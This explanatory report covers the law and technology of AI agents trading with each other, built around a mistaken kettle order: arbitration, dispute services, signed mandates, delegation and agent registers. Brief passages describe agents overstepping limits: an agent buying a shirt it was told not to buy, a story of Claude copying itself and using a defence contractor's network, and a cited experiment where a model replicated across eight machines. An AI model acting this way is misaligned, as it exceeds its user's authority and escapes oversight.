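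An AI agent almost certainly can't bind a German consumer to arbitration. German law requires the consumer to personally sign a document containing the arbitration agreement, by hand or with a high-grade electronic signature, so an agent ticking a box isn't enough.

### McCormack and Hoffman on legal infrastructure

In an April 2026 paper, Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association (AAA), and David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argue that ordinary market development won't produce the legal infrastructure that trade between agents needs. According to the AAA's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, they expect courts and regulators to apply doctrines that weren't designed for AI agents, with costly and unpredictable results. They want the companies building agentic commerce, and the institutions that support it, to shape the rules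 first.

Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) lists issues discussed on its podcast, including ratification and class actions. Ratification could bind a retailer to its agent's unauthorised order for too many kettles if the retailer started selling the surplus. Class actions could follow when one error is repeated in thousands of purchases. If an agent's faulty update booked the wrong weekend for 10,000 travellers at €900 each, their combined loss would be €9 million, enough to justify a lawyer's time even though no single claim would be.

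They also expect arbitration to matter more as agents make payments that can't be reversed, such as stablecoin transfers. But arbitration can block class actions, because US courts generally enforce clauses that require each customer to arbitrate alone. The AAA also earns its income from arbitration, so it has a financial interest in the argument. The paper's most persuasive point is that it is hard to prove what an agent agreed to. Its claim that existing doctrine doesn't fit is weaker, since US statutes have recognised contracts between electronic agents for over 25 years. Hoffman himself observes that courts have adapted old doctrines to new technology one case at a time.

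### Dispute services for agents

The American Arbitration Association already uses AI to make arbitration cheaper. It began with construction disputes that could be decided on documents alone (Gorer 2026, *AI Arbitration*). Under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), each side files its arguments and evidence online and comments on the AI's summaries. The AI then drafts an award, which a human arbitrator can approve, change or rewrite before signing it.

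Both sides have to agree to the process, so the wholesaler could refuse. If the contract called for AAA arbitration, the case would then move to the ordinary rules. The service also handles only two-party disputes, so the retailer would need separate cases against the wholesaler and its own supplier.

Internet Court is built for agents and has no human judge. GenLayer, a blockchain project, and 26 other companies launched it on 10 July 2026, as The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) reports. An earlier test version, described in Internet Court's *internetcourt* (2026), works like this:

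1. One agent writes a statement to be judged, such as "the goods match the agreed specification", with guidelines for the jury. It puts stablecoins in escrow, an account that neither side controls alone.
2. The other agent accepts.
3. After performance, each side proposes an outcome. If they agree, the money moves at once.
4. If they disagree, each submits evidence, in plain text only.
5. A jury of AI models finds for one side or the other, or finds the evidence insufficient. The winner then withdraws the money.

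This avoids the problem of foreign judgments because the money is already in escrow. But the jury decides only whether the statement is true. If the statement is "the wholesaler delivered 500 cartons as ordered", the retailer loses, even though it could have undone the order under German law. An agent that misreads the quantity is also a poor choice to write the statement. When the evidence is insufficient, the money goes to whoever created the agreement. If the buyer created it, the buyer could end up with both the kettles and the money, and the seller would have to sue for the price.

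It is unclear whether an AI jury's verdict would count as an award under the New York Convention. This matters only if the winner tries to collect more than the escrow holds.

Abba Baba (2026) uses simple rules for clear cases, such as a seller who delivered nothing, and asks an AI model only when the evidence conflicts. Stone (2026), in *ADRP*, proposes a technical standard under which an agent can flag a problem but only its user can file a claim. AI panels would handle disputes over transactions of up to $1,000, and human arbitrators would handle larger ones. The first version covers only business deals within the US, so it would help neither the retailer nor the traveller.

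### What a claim costs

The table below compares the cost of filing a claim for each of the two losses. The German court fees are approximate and cover only the first instance.

| Route | €900 | €81,000 | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court in Hamburg | About €180 | A little over €3,000 | Often a year or more for the larger claim |
| AAA's AI-led arbitration | $2,500 | $2,500 | About nine weeks, plus time for comments on the AI's summaries |
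| Stone's draft standard | About $100 | $1,000 | 4 to 24 hours for the arbitrators |
| Internet Court | Under $1.50 | Under $1.50 | Minutes, once the evidence is in |

The Internet Court price comes from Vaughn (2026), *AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce*, and the time comes from Unchained's *How GenLayer Is Building a Court System for Disputes Between AI Agents*. Both sources describe a new service with little track record.

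The AAA's fee is more than twice the traveller's loss but under 3% of the retailer's. German court fees are low enough for either to sue, but suing there yields only a German judgment. The Sociable puts the average US civil dispute at 344 days. If enforcing the judgment abroad took another 344 days, the retailer would wait almost two years. The HanMag trustee spent nine years suing a foreign trader and lost.

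Lawyers usually cost more than the court. Suppose a lawsuit in Singapore costs the retailer €20,000 that it won't get back, and it has a 60% chance of winning and collecting. The €81,000 claim is then worth €48,600 on average, or €28,600 after costs. With the same cost and odds, a claim below about €33,000 isn't worth bringing. The traveller would lose money even if certain to win. EU countries have a simplified procedure for cross-border claims of up to €5,000, but it doesn't help anyone collect in Singapore.

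For small purchases, the only realistic remedies are usually a chargeback or a collective lawsuit. EU law lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people. Such a suit could work against a supplier with an Irish subsidiary, but not against a small shop on another continent.

Collecting can be impossible if the seller took payment in crypto and moved it to a wallet that no court can link to anyone. A freezing order helps only if it reaches an exchange or a stablecoin issuer that can block the tokens.

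### Logs in another country

In variant B, the retailer's case depends on a note in the wholesaler's log, and the retailer may not know that the note exists. Singapore courts can order the other side to produce relevant documents. German courts can too, but they generally expect a party to identify the document it wants. So the retailer might prefer to sue in Singapore to get the evidence, even though lawyers there cost more.

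The retailer's own logs may be with its supplier in California. A US federal law lets a party to a foreign lawsuit ask an American court to order a company there to hand over evidence. In *ZF Automotive v. Luxshare* (2022), the US Supreme Court held that the law doesn't cover private commercial arbitration abroad, so a retailer that chooses arbitration because awards are easier to enforce may lose its best way of getting the logs. It should at least ask the supplier to preserve them as soon as it discovers the mistake, because a lawsuit can last longer than a 30-day deletion period.

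The two sides' records may also conflict. The buying agent's log might show an order for "500 units" while the selling agent's shows "500 cartons". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations agree beforehand on how to resolve disputes, because each will claim that its own agent acted correctly. It also recommends a shared vocabulary for terms such as "place order", since two agents using the same message format can still interpret a field differently.

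The American Arbitration Association and Integra Ledger, a technology company, have published a standard for recording the terms of a deal, which the association explains in *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*. Software converts the exact terms into a short code, or fingerprint, that changes if anyone alters the text. The agents record the fingerprint with the payment, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. Either side can later recompute the fingerprint to show that its copy is the original. The terms can also name the governing law and a way to resolve disputes.

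If the agents had included the quantity in the terms, this would settle whether the order was for units or cartons. It would also prove that the retailer's agent ordered 500 cartons, the fact that hurts the retailer most. To show that it wanted only 500 kettles, the retailer would need a trustworthy record of its instruction to the agent, such as a signed mandate.

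## How an agent proves who it acts for

The wholesaler in Singapore receives an order for 500 cartons from a program it has never dealt with. Before it ships €190,000 worth of kettles, it may want to know four things:

| What the wholesaler wants to know | The answer in the kettle case | What could prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Which software is acting? | A purchasing agent from a California company | A signed web request |
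| For whom? | The Hamburg retailer | An access token or a digital ID |
| With what authority? | To buy 500 kettles at up to €40 each | A mandate |
| Who will pay? | The retailer | A payment credential tied to this order |

An agent identifier is a credential that links an agent to facts about it, most importantly who is responsible for it. An identifier that establishes one of these facts may not establish the others.

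All of these techniques rely on digital signatures. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed a message and that nobody has changed it since.

### Signed web requests

A browser identifies itself to a website with a line of text that any program can copy. Web Bot Auth, a standard that Cloudflare proposed and the internet standards body IETF is developing, adds a signature. The company that runs the agent publishes its public key at a web address. With each page request, the agent sends that address, a signature and an expiry time, and the website fetches the key and checks the signature. The signature also covers the website's domain name, so the website can't reuse it to pose as the agent on another site.

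Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses the same method for shopping. The signed request shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, and it includes a number that works only once, so a thief can't copy the request and send it again. Visa vets the agents and supplies their public keys, so each shop doesn't have to vet every agent itself. The agent can also send signed details that help the shop recognise the customer or take payment.

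A Web Bot Auth signature on the kettle order would show the wholesaler that the California company's software had sent it. It wouldn't identify the customer, because the company can use one key for all its customers. It also wouldn't show whether the customer wanted 5,000 kettles.

### Access tokens

Many websites let one program act on a user's account through a standard called OAuth. Suppose the retailer already had an account with the wholesaler:

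1. The agent sends the retailer to the wholesaler's login page.
2. The retailer logs in there and approves a list of permissions, such as "place orders".
3. The wholesaler gives the agent an access token, a code that expires after a set time.
4. The agent shows the token with each request.

The retailer's agent uses a token that the retailer can cancel, and it never sees the retailer's password. The wholesaler also learns whose account the agent is using. But this doesn't help two companies that have never dealt with each other, since the retailer has no account with the wholesaler to log in to.

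A token also contains little information about the task. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The user may have approved the agent's access weeks earlier, so the token is valid and the shop sees nothing wrong. The instruction not to buy stays with the agent's supplier and doesn't reach the shop.

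*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes adding two tokens to the one that identifies the user. One describes the agent, and the other, a delegation token, links the agent to the user and sets out what it may do and for how long. An identity provider that both sides trust can vouch for the user, so the wholesaler wouldn't need an account for the retailer. The user's instructions still have to become limits that a computer can check, and the paper suggests translating them from ordinary language into permissions that people can inspect.

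### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. The current version, set out in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how much it may pay and to whom. Each type comes in an open form, which sets limits before the agent has found anything to buy, and a closed form, which covers one finished order.

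| Mandate | What it contains | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Allowed sellers, acceptable products, quantities, the agent's public key | The user, or the agent's supplier for the user | The seller |
| Closed checkout | The order as the seller signed it, with a fingerprint of that text | The agent | The seller |
| Open payment | Limits on the amount, payee, payment method, date and repeat purchases, and the agent's public key | The user, or the agent's supplier for the user | The credential provider, the card network and the seller's payment processor |
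| Closed payment | The payee, exact amount, payment method and fingerprint of the order | The agent | The credential provider, the card network and the seller's payment processor |

The credential provider is the company, such as a wallet provider, that holds the user's payment details. The table covers purchases the agent makes while the user is away. A user who is present sees the finished order and approves the closed mandates directly, so the open ones aren't needed.

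If the retailer used AP2, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates from the retailer's instruction.
2. The retailer reads them on a screen that ordinary software controls, not a language model, and signs them.
3. The agent finds the wholesaler and puts together an order, which the wholesaler signs.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that order.
5. The credential provider checks the payment mandates and issues a payment token.
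6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the wholesaler, which checks them and starts the payment.
7. The wholesaler and its payment processor return signed receipts.

Ordinary software has to make every check. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. The limits are meant to contain the damage when an agent misbehaves.

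### The kettle order under a mandate

The retailer's original limit was €40 a kettle. AP2 has no standard limit on the price per item, but anyone can define a new kind of limit. The result then depends on whether the wholesaler's software recognises it:

| Limit in the signed mandate | Who checks it | Result for 500 cartons at €380 |
|---|---|---|
| €40 a kettle, which the wholesaler's software recognises | The wholesaler | Passes |
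| €40 a kettle, which the wholesaler's software doesn't recognise | The wholesaler | Fails |
| 50 cartons | The wholesaler | Fails |
| 500 cartons, because the agent drafted the mandate wrongly | The wholesaler | Passes |
| €20,000 in total | The credential provider | Fails |

The order's price of €38 a kettle is within the mandate's unit price limit, so the bad order goes through. The retailer is safer if the wholesaler's software can't read that limit, because AP2 treats an unknown limit as a failed check. The wholesaler can then ask for the user's direct approval.

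The credential provider can enforce the €20,000 cap without knowing what a carton is. It compares the €190,000 order with the cap and refuses to issue a payment token. The correct order, 50 cartons for €19,000, would have gone through. Because this check comes before the agent sends its mandates to the wholesaler, there would probably be no contract to undo.

The quantity limit is less reliable because the agent writes the first draft of the mandate. If it confuses cartons with kettles at that stage, the retailer sees a line for 500 of the wholesaler's cartons and has one chance to notice the mistake. If the retailer misses it, the order will match the mandate even though both are wrong.

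The spending cap is part of the payment mandate, and the standard checkout limits cover sellers, products and quantities but not the total price. If the wholesaler ships on invoice and doesn't ask for a payment mandate until the bill is due, nobody checks the cap before the contract forms. A retailer that buys this way needs to add a total limit to the checkout mandate or have its own software block large orders.

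A faulty agent could also split the order. Ten orders of 50 cartons at €19,000 each are all under the cap but total €190,000. AP2 forbids an agent from using the same open mandate for another order unless the first was rejected, but compliance depends on the agent's own software. Credential providers may refuse overlapping orders but don't have to. For repeat purchases, the retailer can set a total budget.

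AP2 defines the limit on a single payment in cents, so €20,000 is written as 2,000,000. The budget limit is apparently in whole currency units, since the example given is 1000.00 dollars. A developer who assumed that both used cents would enter 2,000,000 for a €20,000 budget and allow the agent to spend €2 million. One example in the documentation mistakenly shows the single-payment limit as 100.50, although that limit is in cents.

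### What the signatures prove

In a dispute, anyone with the mandates and receipts can check that they belong together and that nobody has altered them. These records show which limits the user approved, what the seller offered, and which order the agent signed, but not whether the agent understood its instruction or the retailer read the screen carefully.

The open mandate also contains limits, not the sentence the retailer typed. If the retailer signed only a limit of €40 a kettle, the record would show that the agent stayed within its authority, which would help the wholesaler and probably the agent's supplier. The retailer therefore needs a separate record of the words "500 kettles". The Fortune essay recommends that the supplier keep the original request alongside the limits.

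Who signed the mandate also matters. The user can sign with a credential from an outside issuer, or the agent's supplier can sign after showing the user the mandate on its own screen. In the second case, a retailer claiming against the California company would be relying on evidence signed by that company about a screen it controlled.

A mandate could change the legal position most when the wholesaler ignores it. Suppose the open mandate allowed 50 cartons and the wholesaler accepted an order for 500. Under agency law, the wholesaler could hardly claim it reasonably believed the agent had authority to buy the other 450. Under article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, it ought to have known that the retailer didn't expect them. The mandate is much stronger evidence than the unread note in variant B because it comes from the retailer, whereas the note was the selling agent's guess. A message to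 a business also normally takes effect once it arrives, even if nobody opens it. A Singapore court would still have to decide whether receiving a mandate without opening it amounts to actual knowledge.

AP2 doesn't set rules for who pays for a mistake. Its documentation describes the mandates as evidence that payment networks can use when they write their own liability rules. American Express's promise to cover errors by registered agents is one such rule, since it depends on comparing the purchase with an authenticated record of what the cardholder wanted. AP2 also doesn't specify how long companies must keep mandates or how a party to a dispute can get them. *VCAP-AP2* (Stone, 2026) drafts an add-on for proof of delivery, escrow and the handover to a dispute service, but it uses mandate names from an older version of AP2.

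The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would require some of these records. According to Fortune, it would generally make certain agents that act for users keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct NIST, the US standards agency, to find or develop ways of verifying that a user delegated authority. The bill would not expressly require records that link up across the agent's supplier, the shop and the payment service, which the buyer of the unwanted shirt needs.

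### Agents that pass the job on

The techniques are much weaker when one agent hands a task to another. Suppose the retailer's agent passes the kettle order to another company's sourcing agent, which deals with the wholesaler. The wholesaler needs proof that the retailer authorised the first agent and that the first agent authorised the second. The current version of AP2 doesn't cover this kind of delegation.

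Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reviewed about 80 sources on identity for AI agents and found that OAuth handles a single handover of authority well but not a chain of them. Each agent in a chain should pass on no more authority than it received, but no standard in use lets the seller at the end verify every step.

Giving each sub-agent a smaller spending limit doesn't keep their total spending under the original cap. If the retailer's agent has a €20,000 cap and gives two sourcing agents €15,000 each, each limit is below the cap, but together the two agents can spend €30,000. To enforce the cap, somebody has to keep a running total across companies that may not know about each other.

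Otsuka and colleagues list five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes: handling delegation chains, checking that an action matches what the user meant, making sure that an agent is still the one that got the credential, weak governance, and the effort of keeping such systems running. They doubt that more engineering alone will help. That seems right for a vague request such as "enough kettles for Christmas", but too pessimistic for a purchase with a numerical limit, because a spending cap works even if nobody has solved the general problem.

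Many companies haven't taken the easy step of giving each agent its own identity. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If a retailer's three purchasing agents share one key, the wholesaler can't tell from its records which of them ordered the kettles.

Thousands of copies of the same agent can run at once, which causes a similar problem. *IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance, such as the copy that handles one user's session. The ID could point to information about the underlying system, such as its safety certifications or past incidents. Without instance IDs, a seller that wants to block one misbehaving agent may have to block everyone who uses the same product.

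*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and a different group of colleagues, sets out a broader plan and compares what agents need to HTTPS, the system that secures connections to websites. The plan includes identity binding, which ties an agent's actions to a person or company that the law recognises, and rollbacks, which undo what an agent has done. For the kettles, identity binding would give the wholesaler somebody to bill, and a rollback would work much like an agreed right to withdraw within four hours. Both need institutions as well as code, since someone has to vouch for the company's identity and the seller has to agree to the withdrawal.

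### Privacy

One objection to credentials is that they make an agent easy to track. Shops could link purchases that a customer would rather keep separate. A seller that could read the retailer's limits would know how much the retailer was willing to pay. In Zhu and colleagues' negotiation experiments, sellers that learned a buyer's budget moved their offers towards it.

AP2 uses selective disclosure to limit what each seller sees. The user signs a document in which fingerprints replace some of the details. The agent then reveals only the details that a particular seller needs, and the seller checks them against the fingerprints. Each fingerprint includes a random number so that the seller can't uncover a hidden product by trying every code in a catalogue. The agent can hide the other shops and products on the user's list, but not the quantity. The spending cap goes to the credential provider,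 and the seller doesn't need to see it.

This answers the worry about budgets fairly well. It does less to prevent tracking, because the agent's supplier still sees everything, and AP2 lets one company fill several or even all of the roles. A company that ran the agent, the marketplace and the wallet could reconstruct the whole purchase. To avoid naming the user to every shop, an identifier could be a number that only the supplier can match to a customer. The supplier would identify the customer if a court ordered it to. That would work badly across borders, because the retailer might have to get the order in another country.

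### How many agents carry proof

Signed mandates are still rare. Lumar (2026), which sells tools for checking websites, classed AP2 as in "early pilots" at the end of July 2026. It found long lists of partners but no verified use in live sales by an outside company. This fits Forter's figures for the week of 23 November 2026, when most agent orders still went through ordinary shop pages, which may have no place to attach a mandate.

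The busiest agent in that week of November 2026 was Meta's Muse, which Amazon says does not identify itself while it browses. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon blocked Muse in September after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon also said that Muse appeared to capture customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse uses passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

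### Whether a shop has to let an agent in

A platform can block an agent even if the agent proves who it acts for. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that logs into users' Amazon accounts and shops for them. Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where the Ninth Circuit held that a platform can withdraw a company's access even if users gave the company their passwords, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. On 9 March 2026, the trial judge took the same view of Comet and barred it from Amazon accounts.

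The Ninth Circuit set that order aside on 4 August. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the ruling depended heavily on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions on where to click. On the evidence so far, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so the court held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its concern that the assistant might not pick the best price.

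On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (Yona, 2026). MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes Amazon's argument that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents". The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, thinks the ruling was correct because users operate the tool. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court turned down Amazon's latest request on 10 September. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint. According to Constantin, it accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from its own servers. The case is now back before the trial court.

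The ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction under the two anti-hacking laws, so it does not establish a right for agents to be admitted to websites. Cooley notes that the court left open claims in contract or tort, and a different result if an AI company's servers contact the website directly. The retailer's purchasing agent runs on its supplier's servers, so the supplier might not get the protection that Perplexity did.

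Amazon now relies more on contract law. It tells Muse users that unauthorised agents violate its Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". This is awkward for customers, because they made the promise. Amazon has little reason to sue shoppers, but it could close their accounts, and shoppers who had broken the terms would have a weaker complaint if a purchase went wrong.

Blocking also discourages agents from identifying themselves, because shops can easily refuse an agent that signs its requests, while one that looks like an ordinary browser may get through. Suppliers will have little reason to sign requests unless enough shops turn away agents that don't.

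## Whether registering agents could work

The wholesaler can do little with a signed mandate if it can't find the company that signed it. Registers deal with this problem for companies, which have to register before they can trade, and for cars, which need a number that can be traced to their keeper. Several scholars and companies now propose registers for AI agents, in which a seller could look up who is responsible for an agent it has never dealt with.

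### Who would register, and what

Hadfield and Koh describe the simplest version, in which anyone who wants an agent to make contracts would register it to an identified person or company, which would be accountable for everything the agent does. The difficulty they see is that few legal systems hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent. This matters little for the kettle order, since a contract binds the retailer even if it is not at fault, but it would matter if the agent broke into a competitor's website while looking for kettles.

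Arbel and colleagues propose registering companies instead of agents. Their "A-corp", or algorithmic corporation, is a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A national register would list each A-corp with its owners and public keys, and a seller's software would check the agent's signature against that list in well under a second. The register could also publish limits, such as a maximum order value or an expiry date, and an order outside those limits would fail the check.

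*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA. Each agent gets an entry tied to a legal person, with a founding document that records who created the agent and on what authority. Its sub-agents appear as child entries. Separate software, the "legal interlock", checks each act against the agent's mandate and any contract with the other side. It then allows the act, blocks it, refers it to a person or forwards it to the company's central system. The public register holds only identities and major events such as a change of owner, while detailed logs stay private.

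ERC-8004, proposed in August 2025, is a standard for registers of AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain. Anyone with a crypto wallet can enter an agent, which receives a number and a link to a description of what it does. Customers can leave feedback on the agent, and outside checkers can record whether they approved its work.

| Proposal | Who registers | What the entry holds | Who checks it | What happens to an unregistered agent |
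|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Koh | The accountable person or company | The link between the agent and that person | Left open | It can't make contracts |
| A-corps | The company's owners | Owners, public keys and perhaps spending limits | The state or a body it appoints | It can't lawfully do significant business, and a seller that skips the check may share its liability |
| AULA | The person who answers for the agent | That person, the agent's origin, its sub-agents and changes of status | The state or an accredited independent registrar | Participating companies' software refuses to deal with it |
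| ERC-8004 | Anyone | A number, a description and feedback | Nobody, before entry | Nothing, unless a counterparty objects |

A register also needs a rule about unlisted limits on an agent's authority. Germany's commercial register lists people with a broad power to bind a business, called *Prokura*, and a private instruction that narrows this power generally has no effect on outsiders. If agents had the same status, the retailer would owe €190,000 despite capping its agent at €20,000, because the wholesaler couldn't see the cap. The order would fail if the register showed the cap.

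### Copies, new names and sub-agents

Arbel and colleagues open with a story about someone who lets Claude fix their slow home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the build number of the Claude that approved the connection.

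It's hard even to say how many agents there were, because the copies started out identical but had different tasks, and agents from different companies worked as a team. An agent's model, instructions and memories can also be replaced one by one until nothing of the original is left.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" from "thick" identity. Thin identity means knowing which person answers for an act. Thick identity means knowing which AI systems share the same goals, so that the law can penalise the right ones. They give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. Punishing Anna won't deter Betty unless Betty cares what happens to Anna.

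The A-corp is meant to answer both questions. Its owners are on the register, which settles thin identity. The solution for thick identity relies on AI systems needing money and computing power to get anything done, both of which the A-corp would own. Whoever holds its master key would therefore have a reason to give wide powers only to agents that share its goals. A-corps that choose badly would run out of money and disappear. This is a theory about how AI systems would behave if they controlled property, and nobody has tested it at scale.

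The wholesaler wants to be paid its €190,000 and doesn't need to know which copy of the buying agent placed the order. For sales, the register should therefore start with the person or company behind the agent and treat the software as a detail, because the retailer is the same however many times its agent is copied.

Renaming is a problem for the same reason. Every large merchant ship has a seven-digit number from the International Maritime Organization that stays with the hull through changes of name, owner and flag. An agent has nothing like a hull to attach a number to, so if a bad record belongs only to the agent's entry, its operator can start a new entry the same afternoon. Hadfield and Koh also ask whether agents should be able to trade their records, which would create a market in reputation. ERC-8004 comes close to allowing this because the owner of an entry can transfer it, so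 a fraudster could buy an agent with hundreds of good reviews. Mastercard deals with a similar trick by shopkeepers by keeping a list of merchants that banks have dropped for reasons such as fraud. The list includes the owners' names, so opening a new shop under another name doesn't erase the record.

In theory, sub-agents are easier to handle. In AULA, a sub-agent's entry remains after the sub-agent is gone, and no sub-agent gets wider powers than its parent. Two sourcing agents can each stay within their own spending cap and still overspend together. Forwarding every purchase to the retailer's central system could also fix this, because that system could keep a running total. A sourcing agent that belongs to another company would have its own entry, and a contract between the two companies would divide any loss.

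All of this depends on every copy of an agent being created with its own interlock. Blycha and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight machines of a small network in four of five trials, after the researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into. They don't claim that a register would stop this. Its only effect would be that registered businesses refused to sell anything to unregistered copies.

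A perfect record of how the agents are related would show which companies handled an order, but a court would still have to decide which of them had been careless.

### False entries

The UK's company register shows how unreliable unchecked entries can be. For many years Companies House, which runs the register, had to accept almost any properly completed form. In 2013 a businessman, Kevin Brewer, registered a company that listed Vince Cable, then the minister responsible for business, as a director. Brewer said he wanted to show how easy it was. In 2018 he became the first person convicted of filing false information with Companies House, and had to pay about £12,000. The UK did not begin requiring directors to prove their identity until November 2025.

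If nobody checked the entries in a register of agents, a thief could register an agent under the Hamburg retailer's name, order 500 cartons and have them sent to a rented warehouse. That fraud is possible now, but an official-looking entry would make it more convincing. A register therefore needs a rule on who pays for a false entry. Company registers usually don't compensate people for losses from false entries, but under the Torrens system of land registration, which Australia and several other countries use, the state generally compensates people who lose their land through a registrar's error or someone's fraud.

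The Legal Entity Identifier is a better model for businesses. Financial regulators introduced this 20-character code for companies and other organisations after the 2008 crisis, because they couldn't tell which firms owed what to whom. Approved issuers check each application against sources such as the national company register. Anyone can read the entry for free, and it gives the company's name and address and, in many cases, its parent.

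More than 2.5 million organisations had a code by 2024, a small fraction of the world's companies. Holders must renew the code every year so that the issuer can check their details again, but in recent years more than a third have let it lapse. A lapsed code still identifies the company, though its recorded address may be out of date.

Since 2022 there has also been a verifiable version, a digital credential that software can check. A company can use it to prove that a named person holds a certain role, such as finance director. The system could be extended to prove that a purchasing agent acts for the company. The wholesaler would then know that the order came from the Hamburg retailer, though not whether the retailer could pay.

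### Why anyone would join

Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to register their agents voluntarily. Some agents will lie about who they are, some buyers and sellers prefer anonymity, and others would rather not ask who they are dealing with. Some people harmed by an agent, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, never chose to deal with it. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require agents to show credentials and businesses to check them, with penalties that could include joint liability for businesses that fail to check.

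The Legal Entity Identifier supports their pessimism. From January 2018, EU rules barred investment firms from trading for corporate clients that had no code, and the number of codes roughly doubled in the year before. But the EU's trade reports accepted clients' lapsed codes, so many clients had little reason to keep paying for them and often didn't.

A shop often can't tell when its customer is an agent, whereas an investment firm knows when its client is a company. Most agent orders still go through ordinary store pages, where an agent can look much like a person with a browser. Arbel and colleagues would exempt people who buy for themselves from the new checks, so an unregistered agent could avoid the checks by passing as one of those people. If the law punished shops for failing to spot unregistered agents, they would probably check everybody or block anything that looked automated.

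A registration rule would be easier to enforce at the point of payment. Banks already have to identify their customers, and a wallet provider that issues a payment token for an agent knows that an agent will use it. Registration can also bring benefits. American Express, for example, promises to cover an agent's errors only if the agent is registered. Blycha and colleagues describe a proposal by Kevin Werbach for three levels of registration, with more legal protection for those who disclose more.

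### Companies that can go broke, and bonds

Arbel and colleagues offer limited liability as the reward, so an A-corp's owners would normally lose no more than they had put into it. The idea has some precedent, since Wyoming and Tennessee already let some software-governed organisations register as legal entities.

Suppose the Hamburg retailer puts €20,000 into an A-corp, which buys the kettles on invoice. After the carton mix-up, the A-corp, as the buyer, owes €190,000. It sells the 500 wanted kettles to the retailer for €19,000 and the other 4,500 on the open market for €90,000. Together with its original €20,000, this lets it pay €129,000. The wholesaler is €61,000 short, and the retailer has lost €20,000 instead of €81,000.

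One objection to limited liability is that it seems to let careless users pass their losses to strangers. Arbel and colleagues reply that the owners would still lose their stake. Courts can also "pierce the veil" and make owners pay personally if they gave the company too little money, mixed its assets with their own or used it for fraud. Someone who ordered the wrongful act, or negligently created the AI system that caused the harm, would have no protection. Arbel and colleagues also argue that if no person could have prevented a loss, making the owner pay deters nobody. If these rules proved too lenient, the law could remove limited liability later.

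The argument about deterrence doesn't apply to the kettle order, because a cap on it would have taken a minute to set. A better defence is that the wholesaler chose to deal with an A-corp and could have asked for payment first, whereas an injured pedestrian has no such choice. However, the proposed register would show the A-corp's owners and keys but not how much money it has. A wholesaler that shipped on invoice would need other evidence that the A-corp could pay.

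A bond supplies that evidence. At Werbach's top level of registration, the agent's operator would post a surety bond, a guarantee that a third party pays if the operator doesn't. The right amount is hard to set. If the law demanded €50,000 per agent, a wholesaler that ran 200 copies of its selling agent would need guarantees of €10 million. If it demanded €50,000 per company, the largest seller and the smallest would post the same sum. If 40 retailers fell for the same misleading listing, a single €50,000 bond would pay each of them €1,250.

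A bond proportional to the payments a seller has taken for undelivered goods would avoid the problem with copies. It would cost more to supervise, because someone would have to track those payments, and like any minimum-asset rule it would keep out some honest small sellers.

### A public register or a private one

Card networks are already building private registers, such as Visa's register of the agents it vets. A network can apply its rules in both Hamburg and Singapore without a treaty, and expulsion is a serious penalty. But its register covers only its own payments, so it wouldn't help with kettles that a retailer buys by bank transfer. A network can also change its rules when that suits its business, and a small supplier that loses its place may have nowhere to appeal.

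Blycha and colleagues want a registrar that is independent of every company that runs AI agents, so that nobody has to trust a supplier's word about its own product. The registrar could be a government office or a state-accredited private body. Their design also depends on a private company, Nooriam, which currently looks after the protocols, though they suggest that a standards body could take over.

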